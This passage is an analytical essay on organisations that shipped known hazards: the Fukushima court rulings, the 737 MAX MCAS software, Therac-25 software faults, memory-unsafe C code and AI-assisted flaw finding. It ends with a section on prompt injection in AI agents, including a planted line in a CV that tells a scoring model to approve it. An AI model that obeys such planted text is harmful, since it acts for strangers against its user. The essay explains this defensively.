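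Some of the historical evidence was also uncertain. The seismologist who led the drafting told colleagues that nobody really knew where the 1611 earthquake had struck. But leaving it out of the count lowers the 30-year chance for the whole trench only from 20% to about 14%.

TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate was for a different event from the 2011 tsunami, although hindsight bias makes it look like a prediction that the flooding of the plant confirmed. TEPCO had assumed an earthquake in the worst position for the plant, and another earthquake off Fukushima would not necessarily have produced the same wave. In 2004 TEPCO's affiliate had put the chance of a 10-metre wave at Unit 4 at slightly less than one in 100,000 a year. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one in the assessment.

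### The rulings of 2025

On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025) upheld the acquittal of Muto and Takekuro on charges of professional negligence over injuries at the plant and the deaths of 44 people, most of whom died during long and difficult evacuations. The lawyers acting as prosecutors argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until it had a sea wall, not that it could have finished one in time. The lower court had reasoned that shutdown is a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so the evidence of danger had to be correspondingly strong. The Supreme Court found nothing unreasonable in the lower court's conclusion that the 2002 assessment did not show a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres.

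Three months later, on 6 June, the Tokyo High Court rejected the shareholders' claim. In 2022 a lower court had ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen (about $93 billion), holding that they should have ordered defences promptly and that these would very probably have prevented the accident. The High Court accepted that the executives needed to foresee only a wave slightly above 10 metres, not one as large as in 2011. But it held that any reason good enough to justify ordering urgent defences would also have justified stopping the reactors until the defences were ready.

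Stopping them would have been costly. TEPCO would have had to close the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant too, and together the two generated the equivalent of about 23% of the electricity its customers used. Fuel for replacement power from fossil-fuelled plants cost at least 11 times as much per unit. The judges therefore wanted evidence that would persuade people worried about electricity bills as well as those worried about accidents, and they did not think the assessment was strong enough. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge nevertheless thought TEPCO should have respected the assessment.

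This reasoning is weakest where it links taking precautions to shutting down. Suppose a wave above 10 metres had a one-in-10,000 chance of arriving each year and would always cause 13.3 trillion yen of damage. The expected loss would be about 1.3 billion yen (some $9 million) a year. The probability is roughly that in a second analysis TEPCO received just after the accident; on the 2004 estimate, the expected loss would be a tenth as large. Either amount is far too little to justify closing two power stations, but it could pay for watertight doors or a generator on higher ground. The judges replied that engineers at the time relied on keeping water off the site altogether, and that nobody would have trusted waterproofing alone against several metres of water. That describes normal practice in 2008 well, but it does not show that partial measures would have been pointless.

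IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* quotes the shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, calling the ruling "logically flawed". He argued that, because earthquakes remain unpredictable, its reasoning would mean nobody could ever be liable. His side planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, from March 2026, mentions no later ruling in the case. Evacuees have done better against TEPCO itself, which must pay compensation whether or not it was negligent. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* reports one such award on 2 September 2026, in a ruling that again found the government not responsible.

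Koichi Kusano, one of the Supreme Court judges in the criminal case, agreed with the acquittal but thought the prosecution had focused on the wrong failure. In a separate opinion, he argued that TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result to the government promptly and had failed to do so for more than two years and ten months. If it had reported promptly, the ministry could have ordered it to protect the plant. Every reactor had to stop for inspection at least once every 13 months, and could not have restarted until it met the order. All the threatened reactors might therefore have been shut down when the tsunami came, even if the defences were unfinished.

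His argument does not depend on whether the evidence justified a shutdown, since passing on a calculation takes almost no effort and does not require anyone to believe it. But it assumes that the regulator would have acted quickly once it had the number. Kusano himself thought this would need careful examination, and the inquiry's finding of regulatory capture is a reason to doubt it.

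## The Boeing 737 MAX: a single sensor and delegated oversight

TEPCO kept its 15.7-metre calculation from the regulator until four days before the tsunami. Similarly, Boeing did not tell its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about a worrying simulator result from 2012. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when new flight-control software pushed the nose down, and he found the result "catastrophic". The software played a central part in two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

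There is much more evidence of commercial motive here than in the earlier cases, so this is the best test of the amoral calculator model. Most of it comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The internal emails and minutes it quotes are therefore better evidence than its own descriptions of them.

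### Why the aircraft needed the software

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The 737 was a 1967 design that sat low, with only 17 inches between the engines and the ground on the previous version. To make room, engineers mounted the new engines farther forward and higher.

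This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the nose was already high, adding thrust pushed it higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the FAA's rules called for a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

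It then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, but the stabiliser can overpower the elevators if it is tilted far enough.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false high reading could make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed, to meet the FAA's requirements on stalls. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

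Airliner designers have long followed the principle that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. A single faulty sensor could put a 737 MAX into a dive, so the design met this principle only if the pilots counted as the backup.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the plane's next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

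A different crew took off the next morning. As with Davis-Besse, the second crew had not learned how the first had escaped the fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began to give false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

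### How the hazard passed the safety review

A false activation could be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on how quickly the pilots reacted. FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. Boeing's hazard assessment noted that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing's engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company told the House committee that it had no record of sharing those documents with the FAA, and that no rule required it to.

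The test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator was a good reason to run more tests. One reaction does not establish how long most pilots would take, but an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS would probably have been less prepared. Boeing later acknowledged that before certification it had not simulated the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS, or what the crew would see and hear when they happened together. The Lion Air pilots had to diagnose the problem amid confusing warnings, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had.

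Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. Notes from a 2014 meeting list a failure of MCAS as "minor" if the cockpit displayed a warning about it and "major" if it did not. But the warning light Boeing had considered would have lit when MCAS failed to activate, whereas both crashes happened because MCAS activated when it should not have.

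The House committee's evidence contains several points at which somebody at Boeing recorded a concern or took a decision that left the hazard in place:

| Date | What people at Boeing recorded or decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took over ten seconds to react to MCAS | Boeing did not tell the FAA, airlines or their pilots |
| June 2013 | Calling MCAS new might lead to more certification work and training | Employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as part of an older system |
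| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS | MCAS went into service using one sensor |
| March 2016 | Managers approved more authority for MCAS | Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | A test flight raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation | Colleagues discounted the concerns |
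| August 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell airlines |

The House committee could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the two requests in March 2016, although they look damning together. Boeing had told the FAA officials who agreed to the deletion that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, and they did not learn about the more powerful version until after the Lion Air crash.

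### Who signed for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to "authorised representatives", employees of the manufacturer who check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid these engineers, but they were supposed to put the FAA's interests first. The House committee documented four instances in the MAX programme in which they did not. At least four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

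The arrangement did put people close enough to the work to notice the hazard. Representatives asked about relying on a single sensor in 2015 and raised concerns after the test flight in 2016. An FAA engineer in another building might never have thought to ask. But the representatives had no specific duty to report their concerns to the FAA, and their colleagues were working to a schedule.

Ending delegation would not have been enough, because FAA managers did not always listen to their own engineers. On the MAX, they certified a rudder cable that debris from a broken engine could cut, although at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had recommended against it. The cable had nothing to do with the crashes.

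Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing presented the successful use of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence for the new aircraft. Thiokol had similarly borrowed its booster joint from a rocket with an excellent record, and in both cases the new version differed in important ways. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an outside review of the certification quoted by the House committee, concluded that MCAS differed enough from the tanker's version that Boeing should have treated it as new.

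### The FAA's estimate

In December 2018, six weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The estimate of 15 crashes implied a fairly small chance of one within a few months. If, for illustration, the crashes occurred at a constant average rate over 30 years, the chance of at least one in any three months would be about 12% (1 − e^(−15/30 × 0.25) = 0.118), and lower in early 2019, when the fleet was still small. An official could therefore have believed that Boeing would probably finish the repair before another crash, but the Ethiopian crash came three months after the estimate. Even so, the case for grounding the aircraft was strong at the time, because each crash was expected to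 kill nearly 200 people and grounding would have removed the risk at once.

This analysis is the closest parallel in the case to the Ford memo, and it came from a regulator with no aircraft to sell. Even here, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, may not have weighed the figures. He told the House committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details.

### What the documents show about intent

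Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive. In 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so this clause alone could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options.

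In the minutes of the 2013 meeting, Boeing employees warned that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They therefore planned to tell outsiders that it was an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. In an entry in the company's database, an employee complained that every "new buzzword" cost money in changed manuals and training. In December 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, wrote that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training.

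Boeing replied to the House committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The FAA could still have failed to understand it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had given the information in fragments to disconnected groups. It believed that FAA engineers who knew all the details would probably have asked for a special study, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

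The documents are strong evidence that people at Boeing calculated the cost of scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that anyone calculated the cost of a crash. Ford's memo gave a monetary value for deaths, whereas Boeing's records gave one for training. None of the committee's main findings identifies anyone at Boeing who thought MCAS was likely to kill people and went ahead anyway. When an engineer asked in June 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might eventually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. He had described roughly what happened in both crashes without recognising it as an accident.

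Knowledge about MCAS was also scattered. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved its 2016 redesign. He told investigators he had not known then that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. If so, he could not have weighed the danger against the money. His account is plausible because he supervised no engineers directly and relied on what they told him, although after two crashes he had an obvious reason to plead ignorance, and Boeing had rewarded him with stock options for keeping to schedule.

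Boeing's use of a single sensor is also a problem for the amoral calculator model, which predicts that companies make cheap repairs. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, so a company that understood the danger and cared only about money should have used it. One possible explanation is that a more elaborate system using both sensors might have needed more training. Boeing's managers rejected another safety feature in 2013, a computed airspeed reading to check against the measured one, partly for that reason. We can only guess whether the same concern counted against using the second sensor.

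Honest misjudgement explains Boeing's conduct before the first crash better than its conduct afterwards. In January 2019, Boeing knew that a crew had lost control of an aircraft while struggling against MCAS, but it still maintained that it had valid reasons for leaving the software out of the training manual. It also asked the FAA to require only the lowest level of training, which meant reading printed material. Some people at Boeing may have sincerely believed that the pilots were at fault, but by then it took some effort to avoid re-examining the assumptions about pilots' reaction time.

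*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) interprets the case as normalisation of deviance, and compares delegated certification with AI developers' assessment of their own models. This interpretation is persuasive about oversight, where trust between Boeing and the FAA had replaced independent checks, but it fits the design decisions poorly. Vaughan developed the idea from NASA, where each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Boeing made its main decisions about MCAS before the MAX had carried any passengers, so there was no run of safe MAX flights to reassure anyone. The long record of earlier 737s may have had a similar effect, however.

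Commercial pressure and ignorance can also work together. Hopkins (2025), in *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety*, blames Boeing's shift in the late twentieth century from engineering towards shareholder returns, and also holds that nobody at the company had a complete view of the design failures. This account fits the evidence better than the amoral calculator model does. Boeing's wish to avoid pilot training gave people a reason to say less about MCAS, which left fewer colleagues and regulators able to notice the danger.

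Hopkins's account explains less well why this happened at Boeing in particular. According to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Boeing’s failures illustrate fundamental flaws in modern business values* (2025), the management ideas he criticises are probably present in most companies created in the last 40 years. Most of those companies have not had a comparable disaster, so something else must help determine which companies have one.

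### The courts and the redesign

The criminal cases have not settled the question of intent. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal that postponed prosecution. But a jury acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, of fraud in March 2022. A judge rejected a later agreement for Boeing to plead guilty, and in November 2025 he dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request. Victims' families challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court.

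The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed by too much. The new version could act only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and its strength was limited so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

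The redesign needed only the sensors already on the original aircraft. It controls the hazard but does not remove it, because the engines are in the same place and software can still move the tail.

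## The Therac-25 and memory errors: when a different design removes the hazard

Boeing's repair left software in control of the 737 MAX's tail but limited how hard it could push. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had left out much of the hardware that limited what software could do on earlier machines when it built the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine. The Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. An older model, the Therac-20, contained some of the same faulty code but injured nobody, so comparing the two can show how much the design mattered.

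The programming language C allows a similar comparison. Engineers have known for more than 50 years how programs in languages like C can go wrong, and Google has published figures on what happened when it started using a different language. The Therac-25 and C are the best evidence for blaming the technology, although they also suggest that the accidents were avoidable.

### One fault in two machines

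The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over an area wide enough to be safe. For deeper tumours, it made X-rays by firing a current about 100 times as strong at a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the X-ray beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger with such a machine is that the strong current comes on while the wrong equipment is in place.

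The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. In the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software for these jobs, according to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They say companies were increasingly deciding that hardware backups were not worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware. They could not get detailed information about AECL's management, so it is unclear which reason mattered more at AECL. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

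In March 1986 an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, set up a treatment with electrons. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and moved on to the bottom of the screen. The program marked her entries as complete.
2. One part of the program loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
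3. She noticed her mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds had passed.
4. The program should have looked for changes throughout those eight seconds. But it cleared the flag that triggered this check after the first of several short delays, so it missed her correction.
5. A separate part of the program, which controlled the turntable, did read the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
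6. The screen showed the corrected treatment and "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine fired a current meant for X-rays with no target or filter in the way.

The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The beam was too strong for the sensors that measured the dose, and they gave a low reading, so the machine reported an underdose and paused with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The machine fired again as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

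When Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the fault, he looked for it in a Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students began, fuses and breakers on this machine tripped, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries were triggering the same bug. The protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on.

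On both machines, people made ordinary typing mistakes that the software mishandled, but only on the Therac-25 could this cause an overdose. Operator care is unlikely to explain the difference, since the students were presumably clumsier than the operator in Tyler. The Therac-20's interlocks made the bug harmless but also hid it, and AECL reused routines from that machine in the Therac-25's software. Years of safe treatment with interlocks were poor evidence that the software would be safe without them.

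The Therac-20's backups guarded against software errors without relying on the software, so they do not seem to have added the dangerous complexity that Perrow warned about.

### What AECL did with the first reports

The organisation still matters, because AECL had several chances to learn about the hazard. After the first accident, in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not.

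After a second patient was burned in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the failure, but it redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic and the Canadian regulator both recommended an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not fit one at the time. The regulator also wanted certain malfunctions to force a full reset, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three.

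A hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported another suspected overdose in January 1986. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had believed this partly because of the claimed 100,000-fold improvement. Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, said that AECL also told him in March that it knew of no overdoses, and that its engineers suggested the patient had received an electric shock. After the second Tyler accident, Hager and the operator found the cause themselves by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough to reproduce the malfunction.

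Kroll and colleagues attribute the accidents to overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators. This is fair, but it leaves out AECL's assurances, which made it harder for hospitals to assess the risk. But better handling of the early reports would not necessarily have revealed the bug. The turntable check that the regulator wanted would probably not have saved the patients in Tyler, because the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for and the beam settings were wrong.

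Fixing the Tyler bug did not make the machine safe either. In January 1987 a different fault caused another overdose in Yakima. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, and the program added one to it several hundred times while the operator set up a treatment. Every 256th time, the counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

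The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe, and had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatments. The final repair plan, in July 1987, included a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Edward Miller, an FDA official, wrote that he could not be certain AECL had found every software fault, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Leveson and Turner also assume in their closing lessons that "there will always be another bug". Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use, which weakens the independence that protected patients on the Therac-20.

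### Writing past the end

An interlock controls a software fault without removing it. For one large class of faults, engineers can do better by writing the program in a different language.

A program stores its data in numbered bytes of memory. In C, a programmer might set aside eight bytes for a user's name, and the next byte might record whether that user is an administrator, with 0 for no and anything else for yes. If the programmer forgets to limit the length of the name, C will copy a longer one into memory anyway:

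| Byte | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (administrator?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | | | | | | | | 0 |
| After "Elizabeth" | E | l | i | z | a | b | e | t | h |

The computer stores "h" as the number 104. That is not 0, so Elizabeth is now an administrator. An attacker can do more with a carefully chosen input, such as overwriting the record of which instruction the computer should run next, so that it runs the attacker's instructions instead. (Prompt injection, in which an AI model obeys text that it was only supposed to read, also turns data into instructions.)

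This is a buffer overflow, one of several kinds of memory error. A memory-safe language prevents it by checking that a ninth position exists before writing there. If there is no ninth position, the program stops or reports an error. That may be inconvenient, like a blown fuse on the Therac-20, but it does not let an attacker take control.

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force warned that a user who could write beyond the area set aside for data could escape the program's restrictions and reach the underlying machine. The panel wanted secure systems to check that data never overflowed its boundary. C, which Dennis Ritchie was developing at Bell Labs at about the same time, does not make these checks automatically. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread to thousands of machines on the early internet, partly by sending a program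 a message longer than the 512 bytes set aside for it. After that, few people who wrote software for networks could have thought the danger was theoretical.

### Why the practice lasted

Old code was already an obstacle in 1972, when the panel did not think it feasible to replace the military's existing computers and programs, even if secure ones became available. It also thought that patching known faults one by one would not make those systems secure. C later became the language of most operating systems, which raised the cost of replacing it.

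Speed was also a constraint. Checking every access to memory takes time, and many memory-safe languages manage memory automatically, which gives the programmer less control over the hardware. These drawbacks are acceptable in a payroll program but often not in an operating system. Rust, a language first released in a stable version in 2015, does many of its safety checks before the program runs and gives programmers control similar to C's. So the practical alternative for operating systems came long after the warning. Programmers also had to learn the new language, while their employers already had staff who knew C.

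The people who use the software usually bear the losses from a break-in. A company that ships a program with a memory error may have to write a patch and apologise, but it does not normally compensate every customer for stolen data or lost work. Managers can therefore fully understand the hazard and still find the repair too expensive, because they leave most of the loss out of their calculation. The idea that decision-makers accept known risks fits this case better than it fits anything in the Boeing documents, although nobody needs to have done the calculation explicitly.

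### What happened at Google

Memory errors were the largest source of security flaws in Google's Android operating system from its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project. Google then began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, reports that the yearly number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and that their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20% for 2025, based on nearly complete data.

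Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. The strategy works because programmers keep finding and fixing flaws in code that stays in use, while new code brings new flaws. Suppose they fix 30% of the remaining memory errors each year and add none. After six years only 12% will be left (0.7 to the sixth power), even if nobody has rewritten any of the old code in Rust. But if they keep writing new code in C, they will keep adding new errors as they fix the old ones.

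Google improved its testing and other defences in the same period, so the falling totals do not prove that the language was responsible. Flaw rates in the code itself are stronger evidence. Vander Stoep counted one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, is some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

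Rust also seems to have been less of a burden on Google's engineers than one might expect. They had to withdraw medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and reviews took about 25% less time. The comparison was not randomised, and teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews became faster after 2023 partly because the team had more experience, so a company new to Rust may not see the same results immediately.

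### Rewriting costs and remaining faults

The case for using Rust in new code is therefore much stronger than the case for rewriting everything. A rewrite takes skilled people away from other work, and can introduce mistakes into code that people have corrected over years of use. Google has mostly rewritten only selected code, such as the parts of its Chrome browser that read images and fonts from the web, where an attacker can easily supply the input.

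Some memory errors survive the change of language. Rust lets programmers mark a passage as "unsafe" and handle memory directly, which they sometimes need to do to communicate with hardware or older code. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such passages. The one flaw Vander Stoep counted was a buffer overflow in a Rust program for reading images, which Google caught before public release. Like the Therac-20, Android had a second, independent safeguard. Its memory allocator had put guard areas around the data, which would have made the flaw harmless by turning an attack into a crash.

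Memory safety also does not help with mistakes in a program's logic. More than 80% of the flaws found in Android in 2025 were not memory-safety flaws. The two Therac-25 faults were logic mistakes too, not buffer overflows. The program wrote to the right places in memory, but it cleared a flag too early in one case and let a counter return to zero in the other, so the machine would still have needed its interlocks if the software had been written in Rust.

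### AI models that search old code

Leaving old C code in place is riskier when its flaws are easier to find, because a flaw that nobody can find does little harm. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that made finding flaws much easier. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model the source code of widely used programs and essentially asked it to find a security flaw in each.

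In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful attempt cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many apps and websites use to play video. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices, and used the number 65,535 in a table to mean "no slice here". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but an attacker could make a frame with 65,536. The program would then mistake an empty position for part of a real slice and write outside its memory. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a security flaw when somebody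 reorganised the code in 2010, which shows that a rewrite can make matters worse. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, according to Anthropic (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

These are a developer's claims about its own product. FFmpeg's developers, who had no product to sell, thanked Anthropic for working patches, which supports at least that part. Carlini and colleagues considered the FFmpeg flaw difficult to exploit, so it was less alarming than its age suggests. As a broader check, they had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

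flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* disputes that one of the finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was a discovery. It argues that MIT had fixed the same code in its own version in 2007, that FreeBSD adopted an unfixed copy in 2008, and that the model merely retrieved the published fix from its training data. If so, the find is weaker evidence of the model's ingenuity, though just as useful to an attacker. It is also a clearer case of a known hazard, because the fix had been public for more than 17 years and apparently nobody had connected it with FreeBSD's copy.

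If an attacker can search a whole operating system for $20,000, people who maintain old software have less reason than before to hope that a flaw missed by experts for 20 years will stay hidden for a few more. Carlini and colleagues report that co-workers with no security training got working attacks from the model overnight. They expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first. For this reason, Anthropic initially limited access to the model to selected companies and open-source developers.

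When Anthropic announced the model, however, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, partly because people had to check each report before sending it on. Anthropic planned to publish the details of the flaws it had described within 135 days of reporting them, which gives maintainers a deadline, unlike a memo that is filed away. The model can also help to write patches, as it did for FFmpeg. But somebody still has to check that each patch works and does not break anything else, and many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers for that.

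## Prompt injection in AI agents: a hazard shipped with a warning

In prompt injection, an AI model reads text written by a stranger and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Writing new code in Rust prevents most memory errors, but nobody has found a comparable change that prevents prompt injection. Companies have nevertheless built AI models into agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They described the hazard in their own announcements, whereas investigators had to reconstruct what managers at NASA and Boeing knew.

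### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

A language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, then predicts a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats. Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV. The software joins the recruiter's instructions and the CV into one sequence. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model processes that sentence in the same way as the recruiter's instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses this example to make the point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

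Developers can put labels around the CV to mark it as data. But the labels are tokens too, and a model learns how much weight to give them only from examples. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested how well models tell one kind of text from another. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, they found that models relied more on a passage's style than on its label. Planted text often worked if it resembled the model's own reasoning. When the researchers reworded it in ways a person would barely notice, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

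Better labels would not settle every case. A user who asks an agent to deal with the requests in her manager's email wants it to follow the instructions in the email, except any that someone else has inserted. Microsoft (2025) points out that developers include text in a model's input because they want it to influence the output.

### The fix for SQL injection

SQL injection looks similar but has a dependable fix. SQL is a language that websites use to send commands to a database. A library's website might take the title a visitor types and paste it into a command that finds matching books. A visitor who knows SQL could type text that ends the title early and adds a second command, such as one that deletes the catalogue.

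To prevent this, programmers use a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank where the title goes, and sends the title separately. The database never treats the contents of the blank as part of the command, so if a visitor types a command instead of a title, the database looks for a book with that name and finds none. A language model has no equivalent, because all its input goes into the same sequence.

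SQL injection remained a problem for a long time even though it had a dependable fix. David C writes that it was first described in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the many websites built on SQL had protected themselves. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, without a complete fix to end it.

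He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### The warnings and the products

Willison wrote about "prompt injection" under that name in September 2022. A 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, which Microsoft cites, covered compromising real applications by planting text for their models to read. The NCSC also warned early about building models such as ChatGPT into other services, according to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*.

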